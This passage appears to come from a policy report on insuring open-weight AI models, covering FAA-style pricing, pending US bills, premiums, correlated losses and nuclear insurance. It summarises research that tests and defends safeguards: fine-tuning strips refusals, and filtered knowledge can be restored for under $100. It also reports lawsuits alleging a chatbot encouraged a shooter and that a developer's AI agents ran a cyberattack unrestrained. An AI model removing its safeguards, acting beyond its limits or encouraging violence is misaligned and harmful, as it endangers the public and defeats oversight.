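Emergency powers have similar limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would also cover fine-tuned copies and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so it would not bind someone who had downloaded the weights independently.

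### How the United States sets the amount for a rocket launch

The amount could be calculated case by case, as it is for commercial space launches under American law. A launch company must show the Federal Aviation Administration that it could pay for harm to the public, usually by buying insurance. The agency calculates a separate figure, called the maximum probable loss, for each launch.

The company describes the rocket, its fuel, its payload and its route. The FAA estimates how the rocket might fail at each point in the flight, where the debris would fall, and how many people and buildings are there. This gives a range of possible losses, each with a probability. The maximum probable loss is roughly the largest loss to the public with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening.

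The company must then insure for that amount, up to a statutory cap of $500 million or whatever the world insurance market offers at a reasonable price, whichever is less. If the FAA finds a one-in-100,000 chance of losses above $60 million and a one-in-ten-million chance of losses above $180 million, the company needs $180 million of cover. If the second figure were $900 million, it would need $500 million. For a launch into orbit, the cover must generally last until 30 days after the rocket releases its payload.

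The method requires less cover for a small rocket launched over the ocean than for a large one launched near a city. Legislators therefore don't have to write separate rules for each type of launch or set one fixed sum for activities with very different risks.

### Trying the method on a model release

Suppose a regulator wants to set the amount for an open-weight model that is good at hacking. It would need the following inputs.

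| Input | For a launch | For a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Period of danger | Minutes to weeks | Years, with no fixed end |
| Chance of failure | Engine tests and past flights | The choices of unknown users; no comparable record |
| Who is exposed | People and buildings under the flight path | Anyone with a computer, or who depends on one |
| Cost of one accident | Estimated casualties and property damage | Scenarios, such as a week without power in one region |
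| Number of accidents | Usually one | Possibly many, some from the same weakness |
| Cause | Debris that investigators can identify | A model that may have left no trace |

The regulator could use tests to find out which kinds of network the model can break into, and past cyberattacks to estimate what a successful one would cost. It might then settle on a scenario with $1 billion of damage, but it would still need to know how likely that scenario is.

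Suppose 1,000 people have both the skill and the wish to use the model for a major attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing the $1 billion loss. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1% in a year and 1% over ten years. If each person's chance is a hundred times smaller, the ten-year figure is one in 10,000, which is still a thousand times the FAA's cut-off of one in 10 million. The scenario would fall below the cut-off only if each person's yearly chance were less than one in 100 billion, and no one could establish that from tests or crime records.

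With a cut-off of one in ten million, therefore, the regulator would almost always have to include the $1 billion loss, and probably much larger ones. The cap would then set the amount for nearly every dangerous model, so the calculation would make no difference. With a looser cut-off of one in 1,000, the calculation would matter again, but its result would depend on a guess, because the $1 billion scenario counts under the first probability but not the second.

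The regulator would also have to lower these probabilities because some victims could not prove their case against the developer. The FAA has less need for this correction because the source of falling rocket parts is clear.

The procedure in the launch method may be more useful than the formula. A regulator could require test results from the developer, publish the scenarios it relied on, and place the model in one of a few bands, each with a fixed amount of cover. Aviation rules similarly set minimum cover by an aircraft's weight. The bands would be crude, but lawmakers would choose the amounts openly.

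### Two mandates that Trout compares, and a European one

Trout recommends a narrow, deep and restrictive insurance mandate for AI developers. It would apply to only a few leading developers and cover only named catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Developers could not meet it with cover from a pure captive. Trout rejects a broad, shallow and permissive mandate, which would apply to many developers and cover everyday harms, with limits of about $100 million.

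Trout argues that insurance adds least where other pressures already make companies careful, and companies have a commercial motive to fix the everyday faults their customers notice. Insuring routine harm could even make companies slightly less careful, with little benefit to offset this.

In the earlier worked example, precautions were worth their cost only if more than $1 billion was at stake, so the effect of insurance depends heavily on the limit. If the developer with $500 million in assets adds $100 million of cover, $600 million is at stake and it still spends nothing on care, even if its insurer sees everything it does. With $2 billion of cover, about $2.5 billion is at stake. The developer then spends about $18 million on care, well short of the ideal $46 million, but the chance of disaster still falls from 2% to 0.8%.

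Weil also wants mandatory insurance to focus on serious harm, but would limit the required amount to what private insurers could pay. Above that level, Weil argues, an insurer is as judgment-proof as a developer, and the premium stops reflecting the danger. Weil expects competition among insurers to produce accurate prices, since an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims, but Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. Critics of regulation by insurance, whose cases Trout reviews, have found insurers underpricing risks to win business.

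Trout's narrow design covers only certain harms, which suits a rule about dangerous releases. But it also binds only a few leading companies, which would leave out the small laboratory or consortium that publishes a powerful model and could not pay. For open weights, the rule would have to bind anyone whose model crossed the capability line, and $2 billion of cover would be far beyond the means of many of them.

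The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for AI in October 2020, when it asked the Commission to draft a regulation on civil liability. Operators of the high-risk AI systems listed in an annex would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. The proposal capped compensation at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. If several people's claims from one incident exceeded the cap, each would receive a proportionate share. If an accident killed 50 people, for example, each victim's family would receive €40,000.

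| Design | Who must insure | Harms covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's broad, shallow mandate | Many AI developers | Everyday harms | About $100 million |
| Trout's narrow, deep mandate | A few leading developers | Named catastrophes | About $2 billion or more |
| European Parliament, 2020 | Operators of listed high-risk systems | Injury, property damage and some economic loss | Up to €2 million or €1 million per incident |

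The Parliament had delivery drones and self-driving vehicles in mind more than downloadable models, as its definition of an operator shows. A "frontend" operator controls and benefits from the system in use. A "backend" operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. A developer that publishes weights and does nothing more is neither, so the duty to insure would fall on the hospital or business that ran the model, while a criminal running it at home would not buy a policy.

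The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive left compulsory insurance for a later review, and in 2025 the Commission dropped the proposal.

### The law as of December 2026

Neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to carry insurance, post a bond or hold minimum capital before publishing model weights. The AI Act requires liability insurance from the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems, but not from model developers.

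The FRONTIER Act contains no insurance, bond or minimum-capital clause, but it does apply to open weights. It gives releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a report on that assessment before or at the time of release. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July.

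The other federal proposals mostly concern who is liable or who may block a model.

| Proposal | Main terms | Financial assurance | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Safety frameworks, audits, emergency orders | None | Covered as a form of deployment |
| CLAIM Act (House draft) | Easier lawsuits against developers | None in the reported terms | No separate rule reported |
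| Senate duty-of-care draft | Duty to design against catastrophe; power to block releases | None in the reported terms | No separate rule reported |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (Senate) | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | None in the reported terms | No separate rule reported |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation; blocking through the courts | None in the reported terms | No separate rule reported |

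Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee put forward a separate framework on catastrophic risks the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply to the developers of AI agents as well as their operators (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Both bills would increase what developers owe without helping to ensure that they can pay it, so they would make the judgment-proof problem more important.

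Senate negotiators had not published their duty-of-care bill by mid-September, when Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised the terms that Reuters had obtained. The bill would apply to the most capable models and let the government block their release, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would also let the government block a model, but only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for legislation in November, none of which is a financial requirement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

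MacCarthy reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. An insurer might therefore have no government assessment to consult before an open-weight model is released.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known state laws on frontier models, rely on safety disclosures and incident reports and require no financial assurance. Weil describes several state experiments with private verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which certification helps a company in court, Virginia is studying the idea, and a California bill to shield certified developers from liability failed. In August, Massachusetts lawmakers were seeking the strictest state safeguards in the country, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies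 Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

Federal law might block a state that wanted to act first on insurance. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside auditing, and incident reporting. A simple requirement to hold $500 million of cover does not clearly fall into any of these areas. But the ban would also apply to state rules that make a release depend on outside certification, if their purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. If a state required an insurer to inspect and approve a model before publication, a developer could argue that this was a form of outside certification.

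Weil thinks Congress could add an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act by amendment, because the bill already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight. But if lawmakers attached the requirement to the existing duty to retain a verifier, it would bind only "very large" developers. The insurance requirement would need a separate trigger to cover a poorly funded publisher of powerful weights.

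## Pricing harm that the developer can no longer control

If a law required $500 million of cover for a dangerous release, an insurer would have to decide what to charge for it. Underwriters usually start from past claims by similar customers, but publishers of open-weight models have made almost none. A publisher can also do little about the danger once people have the model's weights. Scholars disagree about whether insurers could still set a useful price.

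### How an underwriter builds a premium

An underwriter first estimates the expected loss, which is how often the insurer will probably have to pay (frequency) multiplied by how much it will pay each time (severity). If a policy has a 1% chance each year of costing its full limit of $500 million, the expected loss is $5 million a year.

The insurer then adds its expenses, such as inspecting the customer, paying brokers and handling claims. It also adds the cost of capital. A $5 million premium cannot cover a $500 million claim, so the insurer has to hold other money in reserve, and the investors who provide it want to earn more than they would on a safe investment. One reserve can back many unrelated policies, because they are unlikely to produce claims all at once. If this policy's share of the reserve is $100 million and investors want an extra 8% a year, the cost of capital is $8 million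 a year.

Finally, an insurer adds a loading for ambiguity when it does not trust its own estimate. Three experts might put the yearly chance of a loss at 0.2%, 0.8% and 2%. The average is 1%, but an insurer that charges for the average will lose money if the 2% estimate is right. A cautious insurer might charge for 2%, which adds $5 million. Expenses add another $2 million, bringing the premium to $20 million, of which only a quarter is expected loss.

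The insurers that Trout consulted would charge more for this limit, about $30 million to $50 million a year. An outsider cannot tell from such a price how dangerous the insurer thinks the model is. A $40 million premium could reflect a 5% yearly chance of a loss with the additions above, or a 1% chance with much larger additions. In the second case, a developer might save more by making its model easier to assess than by making it safer. Weil sees the ambiguity loading as useful because it works as a tax on opacity.

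### What the insurer can inspect, and when

Publication divides the life of a model into a period when the developer controls the danger and a period when it does not.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer can leave out dangerous material | Others can teach a copy what the developer left out |
| Safeguards | The developer can strengthen and retest them | Others can weaken them |
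| A serious fault | The developer can retrain the model or cancel the release | The developer can offer a new version, but nobody has to switch |
| Information about use | Logs from testers and early customers | Download counts, published variants and news of incidents |
| The insurer's influence | A higher price, conditions or a refusal | None over existing copies |

An insurer can require access to everything in the middle column as a condition of cover, including the records of what the developer removed from the training data. Tests on deliberately modified versions of the model are the most informative, but they are rare. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such tests before release.

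Staged access can supply information that tests cannot. The developer first lets a small group use the model, then offers it to the public through an API, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Casper and colleagues also discuss intermediate arrangements, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's servers while users run the rest. These arrangements are slower than running the whole model in one place, and researchers do not yet know how easily outsiders could reconstruct the missing part.

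A few months of hosted access would give an underwriter the only detailed usage data the model will ever generate. The data would probably understate serious misuse, though, because someone planning an attack has a good reason to wait until they can download the model and use it without anyone keeping logs.

### How well safeguards survive modification

A developer can add safeguards after the main training, for example by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such refusals survive tampering in 21 open-weight language models, five of which had extra defences against it. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful. In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74 after modification while keeping at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

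Filtering the training data is more durable because the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of biological threat material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in their input.

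Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because a model that needed insurance would be far larger than any of these.

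In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured how much it costs to reverse filtering. They trained specialised biology models without any viral proteins. Filtering again had a larger effect on bigger models, and it also cost more to reverse in them. But even for the largest, with 3 billion parameters, about $80 of computing time restored the lost performance. They estimate that someone who has suitable data and knows how to train a model could undo the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' language model for less than $100.

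The figures of 10,000 steps and less than $100 describe the same safeguard. An underwriter should probably treat filtering as reducing the number of people able to misuse a model, without much limiting what the most capable of them could do. Suppose filtering stops nine in ten would-be attackers, but the remaining tenth are the most skilled and account for half of the expected loss. The expected loss then falls by half, from $5 million a year to $2.5 million, rather than by 90% to $500,000.

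The discount should also depend on the kind of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering lasts best when it removes a whole field of science. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A discount that is justified at release may also stop being justified before the policy ends. If someone circulates a convenient set of the removed data in year four, the insurer will have charged too little for the remaining years.

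### Ten years without a correction

If a $500 million loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer selling annual policies needs $5 million to cover the first year's expected loss. It can raise the price or decline to renew before the second year.

If the policy lasts ten years and the insurer cannot cancel it, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, so the expected loss is about $48 million. This is slightly less than ten times $5 million because the policy pays its limit only once. If the insurer can invest the premium at 4% a year until it has to pay, it needs about $39 million at the start.

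The longer policy costs no more per year of cover, but the developer has to pay the full premium before the release, and the insurer has to predict how the risk will change. The yearly chance of harm might fall as defenders repair their systems, or rise as people build better tools around the model. The table shows the expected loss in three cases that look identical in the first year.

| How the yearly chance changes | Expected loss in the first year | Expected loss over ten years |
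|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | $5 million | $10 million |
| Stays at 1% | $5 million | $48 million |
| Rises by a fifth every year | $5 million | $116 million |

An insurer that renewed the policy annually could start at $5 million and adjust that figure at each renewal. The ten-year insurer has to choose one row of the table in advance, and the largest figure is about twelve times the smallest.

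Disagreement about the starting point has a similar effect. If the expert who estimated 2% is right, the ten-year expected loss is about $91 million. An insurer that charged for the average estimate would be $43 million short, compared with $5 million short on a one-year policy. With annual policies, the insurer could reduce the ambiguity loading as evidence arrived, but on a ten-year policy it has to collect the whole loading at the start.

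The insurer could charge for the higher estimate and promise to refund part of the premium if no claims were made. This would make the final price fairer to a developer whose model turned out to be harmless, but would not help a developer that could not raise $91 million upfront.

### Why loss of control does not make a risk uninsurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard list of conditions that make a risk insurable. Losses should happen by chance, and the insurer should be able to estimate how likely and how large they are. Different customers' losses should be independent. The largest possible loss should be limited, and there should be a premium that both sides can accept. The policyholder should not cause losses on purpose or grow careless because it is insured.

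None of these conditions requires the policyholder to control the risk after the policy starts. Insurers cover crops against hail, which farmers cannot stop, and satellites in orbit, which their owners usually cannot repair.

Loss of control makes one part of the insurer's job easier. A company that hosts its model could buy insurance and then cut the staff who watch for misuse, so its insurer has to keep checking. The insurer of a developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to make this check, because the developer has no such staff to cut.

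Deliberate misuse is one of the features of open release that do make the price unreliable. Insurers refuse to pay for harm that the policyholder intends, but they can cover a stranger's attack because the developer did not intend it. However, past frequency can be a poor guide to future attacks, because criminals change their methods when new opportunities appear. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, recall that cyber insurers did not anticipate a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

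Correlated losses are a larger problem. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million loss. It pays an average of $50 million a year. If the losses are independent, $200 million covers them in all but about one year in 300. If every loss comes from the same weakness in the same model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average is the same, but the insurer needs 25 times as much capital. If capital costs 8% a year, that raises the yearly cost of capital from $160,000 to $4 million per policy, compared with an expected loss of $500,000.

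Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions and concluded that dependence on a few underlying models is the one truly new obstacle to insuring AI. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who says insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot readily price an AI provider's mistake that harms many customers at once. When a model's weights are open, an insurer might cover its publisher, a hospital that runs it, and a bank that someone attacks with it. The insurer may not know that the three are connected, because the publisher has no customer list.

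Harm that can't be traced to a model, by contrast, makes premiums too low. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write the attack, the victim and the victim's insurer may never learn that AI was involved. That harm produces no claim against the model's publisher, so the publisher's insurer can safely charge less than the danger justifies. The publisher's insurer also has no record of the harm to use in pricing the next release.

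Forensic research may eventually help identify the original model that an attacker used. Casper and colleagues describe hidden marks that developers can build into a model's weights, and statistical tests of whether one model descends from another. An investigator who seized the attacker's computer could use these methods, but they are of little use if nobody finds the attacker's copy.

The law is also unsettled, and a small change in doctrine can matter more to an insurer than a large change in technology. Geistfeld (2026) writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many tort scholars think victims will usually be unable to prove negligence or a defect because AI decisions are so opaque. The usual remedy in tort theory is to hold commercial distributors strictly liable. Geistfeld objects that this would greatly increase the cost of insurance, partly because liability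 insurance would pay for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers.

An underwriter has to guess whether negligence or strict liability will apply, and the law might change from the first to the second during a ten-year policy. Suppose victims would succeed in one case in ten under negligence and nine in ten under strict liability. A model with a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million of harm would then have an expected loss of $500,000 a year under negligence and $4.5 million under strict liability.

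### Incidents that have not become claims

People have already misused open-weight models in easily documented ways. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and that people have shared language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. An underwriter cannot learn from these records what a publisher owed for the misuse or what an insurer paid.

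No reported judgment appears to have made the publisher of an open-weight model pay for a stranger's misuse of it. The prominent American cases concern models that stayed under their developers' control. In one, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, arguing that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack.

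A publisher of weights could make the first argument more strongly, because it never sees users' conversations. The ruling may therefore be less useful to insurers than they would like. If OpenAI loses because it could have read the gunman's messages, a publisher could still argue that its own case is different because it had no messages to read. Publishers would also benefit if OpenAI wins because a developer has no duty to guard against users' crimes.

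Another suit concerns a cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a non-profit law group has sued OpenAI for failing to restrain hundreds of its own AI agents. The case could help insurers estimate severity if it produces a figure for the cost of such an attack. It is almost no help in estimating how often open-weight models will cause harm, because that depends on what strangers do with their own copies.

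Schwarcz and Wolff want laws that require companies to report AI incidents, so that insurers and governments can build records of them. Cyber insurers started without broad reporting laws and knew little about incidents other than breaches of personal data, which states already required companies to report. For open-weight models, requiring developers to report would not be enough, because a developer may first learn of an attack from the news. Organisations that are attacked would also have to report it and preserve any evidence they have of which model was involved.

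### Examining the model instead of its record

Even good records would go out of date quickly. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) cites data from a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re on how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after it becomes public. The average fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

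An insurer without useful records can test the model itself, but Gallagher Re's main complaint is that this is becoming impossible. Its example is Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gallagher Re warns that if independent evaluators cannot examine the most capable models, insurers will be pricing uncertainty instead of risk, which will probably raise premiums or narrow cover. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) says reinsurers are already adding loadings for uncertainty.

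Once a model's weights are published, anyone can download the model, test it as often as they like and study its internal workings. Rival insurers can examine the same files, so one that finds a danger the others missed can charge for it. In this one respect, an open-weight model is easier to insure than a restricted one. But an insurer that has to set its price before publication benefits only if the developer gives outside testers the weights early, in confidence. What the public discovers afterwards can affect the price of insuring the next model.

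Gallagher Re's second complaint, about benchmarks, applies to open and closed models alike. Developers usually assess models with these standard sets of questions or tasks. The best models now score about 95% on one well-known science benchmark and 98% on a programming one, so the results barely distinguish one customer from another. Some developers also train on benchmark material, which raises the score without making the model more reliable. Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, told Reinsurance News that insurers want to know how models fail, how often, and whether many could fail together. He expects evaluation methods will need significant changes to provide this information.

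An insurer cannot learn from tests, however many it runs, how many of the people who download a model intend to cause harm. Cost is a lesser obstacle. One broad set of tests on a Claude model cost just under $5,000, according to Risk & Insurance, so an insurer collecting $48 million could pay for thousands of such runs.

### Whether a rough price is good enough

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI risk well or make AI safer, based on more than twenty years of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers mostly assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed important technical details. Closer inspection would have annoyed customers, who could go to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security was unlikely to pay less. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which protections worked. After an attack,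 the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept the findings out of the record in case they helped someone sue. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers likewise to help customers limit their liability without doing much to reduce harm.

Weil replies that underwriters can set a price at which they are willing to pay claims without knowing the true probability of a disaster, and can charge more when there is little evidence. Insurers covered satellite launches before satellites had a loss history, and in 1957 they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors when none had melted down. Because premiums would not reflect catastrophes too large for insurers to cover, Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

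The price an insurer is willing to offer may still be wrong. Weil relies on competition to correct it, but that works only when losses are common enough to expose the error. Suppose one insurer thinks the yearly chance of a loss is 0.2% when it is really 1%. It can undercut more careful insurers and take their business, and it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.

Weil's proposal also relies on the insurer keeping some influence while a policy runs, by monitoring the developer and refusing to continue cover until the developer fixes a problem. That suits a hosted model, but with open weights the insurer's last chance to prevent harm from the model is before publication, at the new assessment Weil wants when a developer moves from hosting to publishing. A mandate would have to forbid publication until the insurer had finished that assessment and agreed to the release.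 If the insurer learned of the move only at the next renewal, it could only charge for a danger that already existed.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) responds directly to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, helps insurers price AI risk, so it stands to gain if developers have to buy insurance. Trout says that the underlying research predates the job and that the company did not fund it.

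Trout accepts that insurers may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one. They can still charge according to a company's size, its industry and how widely it deploys its models, and the total they collect can be about right even if individual prices are not. Such pricing gives developers no reason to take more care, but it does make them pay more when they do more of a dangerous activity. Trout thinks competition has made AI companies release models too fast and too widely, so even a crude price could help.

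Charging careful and careless developers the same premium prevents some harmful releases but misprices others, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all powerful releases come from careful developers and cause $5 million of expected harm each, while the other half come from careless developers and cause $35 million each. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone the average, $20 million. This stops careless releases worth less than $20 million to their developers, which is a gain. But it also stops a careful release worth $12 million, despite only $5 million of expected harm, and allows a careless release worth $25 million, despite $35 million of expected harm.

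Trout's measures of activity work poorly for open-weight models. A non-profit that gives a model away may have no revenue, and nobody knows how widely people use the copies. An insurer would have to rely on what it can observe before release, such as training compute and the results of dangerous-capability tests. A premium based on these could discourage developers from releasing more dangerous models, but it could not rise with use the way a haulage company's premium rises with the size of its fleet.

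Trout reviewed insurers' record in four fields to show that they can price rare disasters. The table separates the two ways insurers faced the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Risk | Had insurers considered it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, much closer to the later record than a government estimate of one in 20,000 |
| Major cyberattacks of 2017 | Yes | Cyber insurers' claims came to about 32% of premiums that year |
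| Deaths in a pandemic | Yes | Life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 |
| Business closures in a pandemic | No | Property insurers lost heavily, and courts rejected some of their attempts to rely on exclusions |
| Terrorism on the scale of September 2001 | No | Insurers lost $32.5 billion, then withdrew cover or charged far more for it |

Trout concludes that insurers do well with dangers they know about but cannot measure, and badly with dangers they have not thought of. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for the successes is weaker than it appears in the table. A 1981 study derived the nuclear figure from insurers' premiums. If those premiums included a large margin for ambiguity, the insurers may have come close to the truth through caution rather than good estimation. The cyber figure leaves out cyber losses under policies that were not written with cyberattacks in mind.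 Leung and colleagues explain that the NotPetya attack of 2017 drew attention to such losses. Trout also notes that policy limits and exclusions protected both nuclear and cyber insurers from the worst outcomes.

The sceptics Schwarcz and Wolff think the later surge in ransomware shows that insurers could not predict what attackers would do. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent millions of people to work from home on poorly protected computers, and points out that cyber insurers' results later returned to normal. Either way, cyber insurers could raise their prices within a year. An insurer that had sold ten-year policies in 2018 could not have, so the cyber market's recovery is weak evidence about insuring open-weight models.

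Insurers already know that open models could be misused for hacking or biological attacks. They know much less about what people will be able to do with today's models after ten years of improvements to the surrounding software. Trout recommends that insurers work through possible catastrophes in detail, as an American terrorism insurance programme requires, so that fewer dangers surprise them.

Insurers can also require safeguards as a condition of coverage, even when they cannot price the risk precisely. Trout notes that many cyber insurers refuse to cover companies without basic protections, such as two-step login for staff. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a developer that had not filtered its training data or tested modified versions of its model, even without knowing whether filtering cuts the model's danger by a tenth or by half. The insurer would have to choose its conditions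 well, and Schwarcz and Wolff are right that there is little agreement on which AI safeguards work. Research on filtering offers a starting point for biological risks, but not yet for hacking.

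## Nuclear power and aviation

In June 1957 American insurers wrote their first nuclear liability policy, for a company that transported nuclear material. Three months later Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor owners to prove they can pay for harm to the public and caps their liability. Airlines must also be insured, and in Europe their insurance must cover harm done by hijackers and terrorists. Trout has proposed copying the nuclear scheme for AI developers.

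### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Owners of large American reactors, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses, need two layers of cover. The first is $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, the most the market offers. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, no matter whose reactor failed. They pay these contributions, called retrospective premiums, only after an accident.

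| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge, if that is not enough | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Nobody, unless Congress provides the money | No fixed amount |

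According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the first three layers total about $16.3 billion, and the industry's liability for the accident ends there. Congress would then have to decide whether to give victims more, but the Act does not specify a source for the money.

An accident that did $5 billion of damage would use up the primary policy and leave reactor owners to pay $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the money would take two yearly payments, and collecting the maximum they can owe would take seven.

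Retrospective premiums avoid tying up money in advance, but they depend on the owners still being solvent when the premiums are charged. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that insures the plants themselves, can also charge its members up to ten times their yearly premium after a loss. It therefore requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral, according to AM Best. Under a similar rule, many AI startups would have to provide collateral.

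The Act, as reproduced by OpenJurist, lets the NRC accept self-insurance or other proof of funds for the first layer instead of a policy from an outside insurer. Trout, by contrast, would bar AI developers from using a pure captive.

Small reactors have easier terms. Those below 100 megawatts are exempt from the shared layer and need between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on their capacity and how many people live nearby. The federal government pays for harm above that, up to a total of $560 million. Universities with research reactors don't have to prove they can pay, and the government covers harm above $250,000, up to $500 million. Congress kept these reactors running by taking on most of their risk, and it could do the same for a university that wanted to publish a powerful model.

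### One party to sue

Suppose a faulty valve causes a reactor accident. Under ordinary law, victims might sue the valve's maker, the plant's builder and the utility that runs it. All three would want their own insurance, and insurers would offer each of them less coverage because one accident could produce claims under every policy.

Nuclear law directs claims from an accident to the plant's operator, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. In the United States, victims can still sue a supplier, such as the maker of a faulty valve, but the operator's policy covers anyone who contributed to the accident except the federal government. The Paris Convention, a treaty mainly among western European countries, goes further and normally allows claims only against the operator or its insurer. Under both systems, insurers can commit all the money they are willing to risk to a single operator's policy.

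If the NRC declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a release with severe effects outside the site, the operator and its insurers also give up most legal defences. Victims must then prove that the release harmed them, but not that anyone was careless.

### How nuclear insurers set prices and inspect

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the NRC, describes how American Nuclear Insurers, the only American nuclear liability pool, sets its premiums. Accidents are too rare to price the risk from statistics alone, so the underwriters rely mostly on judgment. They compare each reactor's type, size, containment and operating history, and the number of people and value of property nearby. Size and location usually affect the premium most.

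The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers Trout consulted would charge a frontier AI developer $30 million to $50 million for the same $500 million of cover, roughly 27 to 45 times as much. The nuclear price reflects decades of operation without a catastrophic claim, so it is a poor guide to what insurers would charge for a new technology.

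The pool also corrects its prices afterwards. It puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, and after ten years it returns part of the money if claims have been low. In 2018 the insurers refunded $53 million, about 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. This system suits a risk that nobody can measure well, and a pool for AI developers could use it. But the refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so a single owner can increase its refund only slightly by being more careful than the rest.

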